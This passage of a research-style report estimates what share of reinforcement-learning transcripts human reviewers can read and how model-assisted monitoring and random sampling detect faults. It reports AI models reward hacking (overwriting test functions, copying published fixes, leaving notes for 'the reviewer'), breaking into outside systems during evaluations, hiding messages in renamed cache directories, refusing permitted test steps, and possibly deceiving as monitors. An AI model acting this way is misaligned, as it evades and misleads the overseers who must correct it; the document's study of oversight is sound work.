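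Tülu 3 8B produced at most 76 million tokens a day, and FlashNext-RL produced about 3.3 billion a day at the speed of its 11 measured steps. That 44-fold difference is larger than the 17-fold difference between a team of three and a team of fifty.

### Reading less of each transcript

People can see more transcripts if they read less of each one. The table shows how this would change the central case for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, in which ten people have a total of 1,040 hours over the 26-day run.

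| What the team does | Transcripts covered | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each transcript, at two hours each | 520 | 0.022% |
| Reads each transcript in full | 1,770 | 0.075% |
| Skims, at 450 words per minute | 3,340 | 0.14% |
| Scans for particular words, at 650 words per minute | 4,830 | 0.21% |
| Reads only the final answers, at 500 tokens each (assumed) | 39,600 | 1.7% |

Only the first two rows count towards the reading share. Skimming at Carver's speed would almost double the number of transcripts covered, but the readers would miss much of the reasoning. Scanning by eye is a poor use of time, since a computer can search all 2.4 million transcripts for a word.

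Reading only the final answers increases the share most, covering more than 20 times as many transcripts as reading in full. This assumes that answers average 500 tokens, which take about a minute and a half to read. If they averaged 250 tokens, the share would be 3.4 per cent, though that leaves out the time spent opening each transcript.

A team that read only the final answers would skip the reasoning, and for maths and code the verifier has already checked those answers. If a developer reported that staff had "reviewed 1.7 per cent of transcripts" in this way, the staff would have read less than 5 per cent of the text in each one.

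### Counting development runs

All these shares cover only the final run. Morrison and colleagues report that the machines generating Olmo 3's transcripts used 909,581 GPU-hours across development and final runs, of which the final runs used 79,537. If every GPU-hour produced the same amount of text, all the runs together produced 11.4 times as much as the final runs alone.

Applying this ratio to the Olmo 3.1 32B Think run gives

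26.4 billion × 11.4 ≈ 300 billion tokens,

or about 7,900 person-years of reading. The 1,770 transcripts that ten people could read in 26 days would then be about 0.007 per cent of the total instead of 0.075 per cent.

The ratio is only approximate for this run because it covers the 7B and 32B models together. Development also took longer than the 26 days of the final run, so a team reading from the start would have had more time. If development produced text no faster per day than the final run did, a team with all ten readers working throughout the project could have read at least 0.075 per cent of the text.

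## What developers report that people have read

Ten people could have read an estimated 0.024 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's transcripts while the model trained. Two well-known projects that trained models with human feedback published enough figures to compare with that estimate.

### Human feedback before reasoning models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which better things happened. A second program learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward, as in the later InstructGPT. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

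The researchers describe this as feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and their Atari settings allow a check. Each clip covered 25 timesteps, and a run lasted 50 million:

5,500 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 timesteps ÷ 50 million = 0.55 per cent.

The contractors watched about 5 hours out of 926 hours of play, counting 15 timesteps as one second. The share watched seems to have been above 1 per cent in one side experiment, which taught the agent to keep level with other cars in a racing game. That experiment used roughly 1,300 comparisons over 4 million frames, so the share was about 1.6 per cent if a frame is one timestep.

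These are shares of playing time, and nobody had to watch a whole game, so they are not strictly shares of what people read. The Atari figure is still more than 20 times the estimate for R1-Zero.

Software chose which clips the contractors saw. It drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, used three versions of the reward predictor to predict the preferred clip in each, and passed on the pairs where the predictions differed most. The software therefore processed clips covering about 5.5 per cent of the run, and people saw a tenth of those. On some tasks in Christiano and colleagues' tests, the agent did better with randomly chosen pairs. Developers now use a similar selection process for transcripts.

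The timing of the feedback also mattered. In one test, software replaced the contractors, chose whichever clip earned the higher reward in the game, and made all its comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the same volley went on endlessly. The reward predictor captured only part of what the game rewards because it had learned only from early play.

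OpenAI's contractors read much more text for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which works out to between 132,000 and 297,000 outputs. Contractors also scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Two contractors agreed on which output was better about 73 per cent of the time.

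The reinforcement-learning stage then ran for 256,000 episodes per model. The number of outputs people had judged was therefore between half and slightly more than the number one run produced, though most of those outputs did not come from the run. OpenAI's team could have read the episodes too. Responses had at most 1,000 tokens, so reading all 256,000 would take at most 13,400 hours at average speed, or about 336 hours for each of the 40 contractors.

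A large company can pay for far more human attention than that. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's contractors held 133 million chats in the roughly eleven months to April 2026. Assuming each chat took a person one minute, the total would be about 1,100 person-years, more than the 680 needed to read everything R1-Zero wrote. These chats were not training episodes, and the figure does not measure how closely the contractors read the replies.

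### Counting words instead of reading

To track how R1-Zero's reflection on its own work developed, DeepSeek had three experts list words that suggest reflection, then counted how often the model used them over the course of training.

A program can count reflective words across millions of transcripts, and people only have to write the list of words. The count shows whether the model uses these words more often, but not whether its reflection is any good. It would not distinguish R1-Zero's "aha moment", after which the model repeats its earlier algebra, from a passage in which the model found a real mistake.

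A word count and the averages that the Tülu 3 developers tracked do not add to the share of transcripts people have read, because both can be produced without anyone opening a transcript.

### How a model screens transcripts for people

Developers who want more than word counts often have a model read first. The usual process has five steps:

1. The training software saves each transcript with its reward.
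2. A model reads all the transcripts or a sample of them, looking for listed problems such as reward hacking.
3. It flags the suspicious ones and gives a reason.
4. People read the flagged transcripts, or the passages the model picked out, and decide whether each flag is right.
5. The developers cancel the reward, repair the task or return to an earlier saved version of the model.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large open models by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives examples of what such a reader can find. In one coding task, the model had to fix a bug in an old version of the testing tool pytest. It wrote that it would check for a more recent fix, then installed a newer release and read the source code. A patch copied this way can pass the tests, so the verifier would reward it, but someone reading the transcript would see that the model had looked up the answer.

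People could not read every transcript from that training. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 25,088 episodes, and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. An average transcript had 110,000 to 150,000 tokens and would take six to eight hours to read. Reading all the transcripts from one step would take 71 to 97 person-years. Seven to ten steps produced as much text as R1-Zero's entire training is estimated to have produced.

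Xiaomi therefore gave most of the checking to models. Before training, a coding agent attempted each coding task four times. An auditing agent received all four transcripts, the tests and a reference solution, worked out what a correct solution required, and compared its verdict with the reward. The tests were probably too weak if it judged a rewarded solution wrong, and probably too strict if it judged a failed solution right. Another agent tried to cheat on the prepared tasks, and the developers kept fixing the loopholes it found until it could no longer cheat on any task.

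Xiaomi audited transcripts "regularly" during training. A grading agent also compared attempts at the same task and cancelled the reward for any confirmed hack before the model was updated, so training did not have to wait for human review. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7 per cent of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger model. That figure includes judging the quality of solutions that were not hacks.

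Xiaomi puts the logged share of confirmed hacks below 2 per cent. At 25,088 episodes per step, that could mean up to about 500 transcripts per step, which would take 2,900 to 4,000 hours to read. Checking all of the grader's decisions would require a large staff.

The same problem limits any arrangement in which people read what a model flags. Screening can give people better transcripts to read, but it cannot increase the number they can read in full before the run ends. For ten people to read every flagged transcript from R1-Zero in that time, the model could flag only about one in 4,100. If it flagged 1 per cent, they would have 53,000 transcripts to read, which would take about 340 days at four hours a day each. The run lasted just over eight days.

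The share of transcripts that monitoring models read also varies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two simple monitors for training runs in which a model scores answers against a list of criteria. Each monitor examined three transcripts from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps, or 48 per run. In a run as large as R1-Zero's, that would be about one transcript in 111,000. Ten people reading without a model's help would cover 27 times as many transcripts as one of these monitors.

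A fixed list of problems also goes out of date, since a model may learn new ways to cheat as training continues. *SearchArt* (2026) describes an auditing system for a web-search agent that keeps a written guide to known tricks, with examples and rules for judging them, and adds any new errors and tricks after each experiment. A separate tool compares successful and failed transcripts for signs such as invalid tool calls and repetition.

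### What Anthropic discloses about its reviews

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's screening in unusual detail, but it counts environments instead of transcripts. An environment here is a task, or a set of related tasks, with its tools and scoring rules, and the model can produce any number of episodes in it.

Anthropic began building its monitoring tools after it failed to detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) into an automated review of all environments before and during training. People decided what to do about the environments it flagged.

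By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments used for its production models for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairing them.

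Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss. A count of transcripts read would not have revealed this problem, because the reviewers had seen the flags but misjudged them.

Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of transcripts that people read at any stage, or the share that the automated system read. Reviewing all environments doesn't require reading all their transcripts, so the share that people read can't be calculated for any of Anthropic's models.

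In February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic noticed during the training run, discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version saved before the model learned these habits.

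Anthropic reviewed its evaluations, the tests it runs on models, less thoroughly than its training environments. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside organization. US Rep. Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

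The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes part of this in a later assessment, writing that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It also expects monitoring of reinforcement learning to become harder as models advance.

Since July, Anthropic has run a classifier during evaluations. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a modified version into its higher-risk training environments, some of which will stay closed until people have reviewed them by hand.

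The table gives the coverage figures published for these arrangements. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Arrangement | What software or a model examined | What people examined |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games, 2017 | Pairs of clips covering *about 5.5%* of the run | *0.55%* of the run |
| Xiaomi, coding tasks before training | Four attempts at each task | – |
| Monitors for rubric-based training | 48 transcripts per run | – |
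| Anthropic, training environments | All environments | Flagged environments (over 10% of the total in April 2026) |
| Anthropic, most evaluations before July 2026 | A sample of transcripts | – |

(Figures in italics are calculated.)

### How three people worked through 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail how a few people reviewed a very large set of transcripts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The transcripts came from an evaluation, not from training, so they do not count towards the share of any training run that people have read. The review still shows how much a small team can review with help from models.

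Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged. If all three had read for ten hours on each of the six days, they would have covered

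3 people × 60 hours × 19,040 tokens per hour ≈ 3.4 million tokens,

which might be a single transcript. The messages would have been almost as difficult to read in the time. There were about 63,000 of them, not counting the files, and at ten seconds each they would have taken 175 of the team's 180 hours.

The team therefore divided the work into three stages:

| Stage | Who or what did it | Material |
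|---|---|---|
| Search | OpenAI, using text searches | From at least tens of thousands of agent runs to about 1,300 transcripts |
| Screening | GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running as many agents at once | The 1,300 transcripts and the messages |
| Reading | The three researchers | A small number of extracts, with spot checks of the model's analysis |

For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps in this set, and for the last visit OpenAI added every transcript from the relevant week that contained the address of the agents' main message board. To check the larger set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. A person can make this check without reading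 full transcripts.

For the screening stage, OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. At that speed, a model could process the estimated 25.8 billion tokens from R1-Zero in a little over an hour. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including the analysis of the messages. Xiaomi's grader cost less for an entire training run, but Xiaomi was probably counting its own computing costs, while METR's estimate is in credits for a commercial service.

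The researchers had little time to check the results. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which would take one person about 35 hours to read, assuming 500 words per page. The extracts were also hard to interpret without the surrounding text. METR acknowledges that the team often had to rely on the agents' conclusions.

Some of those conclusions were wrong. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one summary, it did not make clear that an action was deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have made the action sound too serious.

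The screening model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was itself under investigation, since about 5 per cent of the agents involved were running it. METR found no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out and was not confident it would have noticed. Xiaomi's training raises a similar question, because an earlier version of the model graded the newer version's work on office tasks.

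METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It also thinks the investigation would have been infeasible in six days without the agents.

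## What a small reading share does and does not show

A small reading share is easy to turn into an argument about safety:

1. Training produces far more text than people can read.
2. If nobody reads the transcripts in which a model misbehaves, people don't notice the misbehaviour.
3. So developers can't rely on people who review the results to catch bad behaviour during training.

The claim about volume holds for the large runs, since ten people could have read only about 0.024 per cent of R1-Zero's transcripts. The claim about unread transcripts is weaker, because if a model cheats in 50,000 transcripts, readers need to find only one of them to discover the cheating.

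### Who makes the argument and who resists it

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) make a version of the argument about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare finished models. A benchmark run can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, and they conclude that relying on people to review it is infeasible. One person reading 2,000 hours a year would take about 26 years to read a billion tokens. They propose using scanners instead, programs that each search transcripts for one kind of flaw. Their scanners are language models with written instructions.

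Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that nobody can read everything, but they recommend reading some transcripts before building a scanner. In their example, models did unexpectedly badly on a hacking test. The researchers read some low-scoring transcripts and saw that the agent had refused key steps as "too dangerous" or had given up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" then found only a few of the refusals, because the models refused in many different ways. Dubois and colleagues add that reading alone doesn't establish how common a fault is, which takes a systematic count.

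Another response is to hire more readers. *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests paying about 1,000 people a total of $5 million a month to read transcripts that a monitoring model has flagged. It assumes that training at a leading company produces 10 trillion tokens a month and that the monitor flags one in a thousand, which leaves 10 billion tokens, or 10 million per reader. Someone reading four hours a day at average speed covers about 1.6 million tokens in a month of 21 working days.

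The plan closes the gap by assuming that software for browsing transcripts makes people ten times faster, which in practice means skipping most of the text. Reading all of it would take about 6,250 people. A commenter who asked Claude Opus 5 about the plan reported that the model put the cost at no less than six times the plan's estimate.

People who see only flagged transcripts also never learn what the monitor missed. The writer thinks people are needed for exactly those cases, and suggests occasionally adding a randomly chosen transcript to the flagged ones.

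### How many transcripts people need to read

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of a run's transcripts, and people read n transcripts chosen at random, the chance that they meet the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula does not include the size of the run. When people read a large part of the run, their chance of finding a fault is slightly higher than the formula gives. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts has a fault, people who read 600 have a chance of 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent, of seeing at least one. This chance is the same for the Tülu 3 8B run, where 600 transcripts are 0.6 per cent of the total, and the R1-Zero run, where they are 0.011 per cent.

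| Transcripts read at random | Fault in 1 in 20 | Fault in 1 in 100 | Fault in 1 in 1,000 | Fault in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73% | 12% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

Two runs with the same reading share can therefore give people very different chances of finding a fault. Ten people could read almost the same share of the transcripts from R1-Zero and from the 11 measured steps of FlashNext-RL. For R1-Zero, that share is about 1,300 transcripts, so the readers would almost certainly come across a fault that appears in 1 in 100. For FlashNext-RL, it is three or four transcripts, so their chance of coming across the same fault is 3 to 4 per cent.

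The formula implies that people need to read about 3 ÷ p transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault at least once, which is 300 for a fault in 1 in 100 transcripts and 3,000 for one in 1 in 1,000. The reading time depends on the length of the transcripts but not on how many the run produces. Reading 3,000 average transcripts from R1-Zero would take about 760 hours. Reading 3,000 of the much longer transcripts from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 would take 9 to 12 person-years.

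### Random selection and recognizing the fault

The formula works only if every transcript is equally likely to be selected. A team that reads the shortest transcripts, or the ones that look interesting, can't use it.

Choosing transcripts deliberately can still be a better use of time. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at attempts that nearly ran out of turns, scored just above or below the pass mark, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may mean the model found a shortcut. But a sample chosen this way doesn't show how common its faults are in the whole run.

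*Hodoscope* (2026) offers a way to compare reading orders by the share of an agent's actions a reviewer inspects before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. A reviewer who picks actions at random would inspect about 1,000 on average before finding a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 actions. A good order would reduce that number.

The reader must also recognize the fault. If a reader notices a share s of the faults that they read, the chance of finding at least one becomes

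1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ.

Mohl and colleagues used assumptions of this kind to calculate how many transcripts a reader or scanner must check without finding a flaw to be confident that fewer than 5 per cent have one. Readers who catch 80 per cent of flaws need to check about 75 transcripts, and a scanner that catches half needs to check about 120. By the same arithmetic, readers who catch every flaw would need to check 59 for 95 per cent confidence.

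Eighty per cent may be too high for some flaws. Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found verified problems that were difficult or impossible for their human reviewers to identify without help.

For some faults s is close to zero, and then no number of transcripts is enough. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case from the 2017 work on learning from human preferences. People judged from a single camera angle whether a robot was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. More judges watching the same view would have made the same mistake.

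The LessWrong writer expected any attentive person to notice strange tool calls and web requests, because these are harder to hide than a motive. A commenter replied that the agents' message board was unconventional. The agents had passed messages by renaming directories in a shared cache, and the commenter asked whether a reader would have thought to look there beforehand.

Other commenters worried that acting on what readers find selects for models that misbehave less visibly. That is a good reason not to treat a clean sample as proof of good behaviour, but it applies equally to monitoring by software, and a developer that stopped checking transcripts would miss visible faults too.

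### Faults that earn a reward become common

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so a trick that fools the verifier should spread. In *Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a small Qwen model could pass coding tasks by overwriting the function that tested its code. It learned to do this within about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed, and afterwards it cheated 79 per cent of the time in their test environment. At that rate, three random transcripts would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one case.

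A small sample is most likely to contain the cheating that training reinforces most, provided that somebody reads the sample late enough in training. This is the best reply to the claim that unread faults go unnoticed.

But by then the model has learned the trick, and the developer has to fix the environment and go back to an earlier version. Good screening also makes the remaining cases harder to find by chance. In Xiaomi's logs, for example, the share of confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, people would need to read about 150 random transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, which would take roughly 860 to 1,170 hours.

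Faults that earn no reward don't spread in this way. An agent that occasionally probes a system outside its task, and gets no reward for it, may keep doing so at the same low rate throughout the run.

### Repeated prompts and the last training step

Much of the text in a run is repetitive. R1-Zero made about 26 attempts at each of 208,000 questions, or 60 if it had only 88,000. Reading one transcript per question would take 11 to 26 person-years, instead of the 680 needed to read everything. That is still far too much for ten people in eight days.

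Repetition also affects how people should choose their sample. If a broken test lets the model cheat in every attempt at 1 in 100 questions, someone who reads one attempt at each of 600 questions is almost certain to see the cheating. Someone who reads all 16 attempts at each of 37 questions, or 592 transcripts, has only a 31 per cent chance of seeing it.

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a small part of a run can stand in for the whole. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on maths problems for 1,000 steps. Each step had 256 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and they saved all 4,096,000 episodes. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model for 200 updates to imitate only the 4,096 episodes from the last step, including the wrong answers, without using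 rewards.

The imitator nearly matched the scores of the model that had gone through all 1,000 steps. A separate run on logic puzzles gave the same result. Sheng and colleagues measured the gap as the average difference between the two in the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts, with k from 1 to 32.

| Test | Gap before any training (percentage points) | Gap after imitating the last step | Gap after imitating all 1,000 steps |
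|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 71.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Just 16 episodes from the last step produced about three quarters of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, but the full improvement took about 2,048.

In another experiment, the imitator trained on the episodes in reverse order, with one update per step. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from about 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57 per cent as it reached the earliest episodes. It ended up performing like the model that had written the episodes it imitated last.

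The model still needed the other 4,091,904 episodes to learn to write the last batch. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing goes into finding better responses, and comparatively little into learning from them.

Imitating only the last training step wasn't always enough to match the original model. For SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, it took the last 50 of 1,500 steps, or about 1.6 million episodes, to come within a percentage point of the original on school maths problems. In a maze task, the original model solved 25.2 per cent of mazes, compared with 15.7 per cent for a model imitating the last step and 24.7 per cent for one imitating the last ten. All the language models in these last-step tests were small, and none used tools.

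Sheng and colleagues compared test scores, which is the more important limit for anyone looking for misbehaviour. A model that cheated in 1 in 1,000 responses could score almost the same as one that never did. The experiments show that the last step contains most of what the model learned about solving problems, but not that it contains every habit the model picked up.

Reviewers have reason to read mostly from the end of the run, because 600 transcripts from the last steps are better evidence about the final model than 600 spread evenly over the run. The model that wrote the last batch is only one update away from the final model, while most of the evenly spread transcripts come from weaker versions. Reading the whole last batch in this experiment would take at most about 1,320 hours, since the imitation runs used no more than 6,144 tokens per episode.

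### Behaviour that appears late

Reading transcripts from only the last training steps misses faults that appeared earlier and then disappeared. If an agent breaks into an outside system at step 300, the damage is real even if the final model would never do it. A sample from one period of training can also miss behavior that appears in the next.

For example, Guo and colleagues counted how often R1-Zero wrote "wait", one of the reflective words on their list. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Over the whole run, reflective words became five to seven times as frequent.

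At the run's average pace, step 4,000 came after about three days. A team that read transcripts only from those three days would have seen almost nothing of the model's habit of writing "wait", which later became famous. Some of the later rise in the word's use may be due to length, because DeepSeek raised the cap on response length at step 8,200 and longer responses have more room for the word.

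Reading transcripts from throughout the run would solve this problem. A random sample of 1,300 transcripts from all 10,400 steps would include about 300 from after step 8,000, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of anything that occurred in 1 in 100 of those later transcripts.

Cheating can also start late. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes runs in which researchers gave the scoring model a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words, and recorded when a small model began to exploit it. The small model exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

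On one set of instruction-following tasks, the model began using the favoured words at step 116 but did not begin praising its own answers until step 478. In almost every case, the shortcut became at least 40 per cent more common in the 100 steps after it began, so reading a small sample of transcripts every 100 steps or so would probably have caught it soon after it took hold.

The two remaining runs never showed the shortcut. The researchers suspect the model rarely produced the rewarded behaviour by accident and might have needed many more steps to discover it. Similarly, Xiaomi's developers kept auditing throughout training because the model might find shortcuts that their checks before training had missed.

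### Runs with many kinds of task

A single random sample can also include too few transcripts from the smaller parts of a varied run to reveal faults there. *MiMo-V2.6* gives the mix of training tasks as 68 per cent coding, 13 per cent visual design, 12 per cent general tool use, 4 per cent cybersecurity and 3 per cent following information in a long context. If the transcripts divide in the same way, 600 random ones would include about 24 from cybersecurity. If 1 in 100 cybersecurity transcripts had a fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them would be only 21 per cent.

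Reading 600 transcripts from each of the five kinds, 3,000 in all, would fix this. Covering every environment would take far more reading. The general office tasks alone used thousands of environments, and reading 300 transcripts from each of 1,000 environments would take roughly 870 to 1,180 person-years. Transcripts also vary with the software around the model. During Xiaomi's run, one harness, the program that passes messages between model and tools, produced episodes less than half as long as the others did on the same coding tasks.

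Readers can catch some faults without sampling every environment, though. *MiMo-V2.6* lists cases from five software projects in which the model looked for the published fix instead of working one out. It installed a newer release, downloaded a file, copied the latest code, read an old bug discussion, or searched for later versions. Someone who had read the transcript from any one of these projects would know to look for the same habit in the others. Separate samples matter most for faults specific to one environment, such as a solution that the developers forgot to delete.

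### The conclusion that survives

The argument fails as a general claim about people and training. A team that reads a few hundred to a few thousand random transcripts, spread over the whole run with extra ones from the last steps, can expect to find any fault that it would recognize and that occurs in at least 1 in 100 transcripts. To expect the same for each kind of task, the team needs to read several hundred transcripts of each kind. Ten people could have done this for R1-Zero. Agentic runs with transcripts of 100,000 tokens or more would require a much larger team or more time than the run allows.

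People who read only a small share of transcripts are likely to miss faults that are rare, confined to a few environments or of a kind they wouldn't recognize. If R1-Zero had done something seriously wrong in 1 in 100,000 episodes, it would have happened about 53 times, and ten people reading a total of 1,300 random transcripts would have had a 1.3 per cent chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would have taken about 300,000 transcripts, or 38 person-years of reading.

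The reading share is the right measure for faults this rare. If a fault occurs exactly once in a run, the chance that random reading finds it equals the share of transcripts people read, which is about 1 in 4,100 for R1-Zero.
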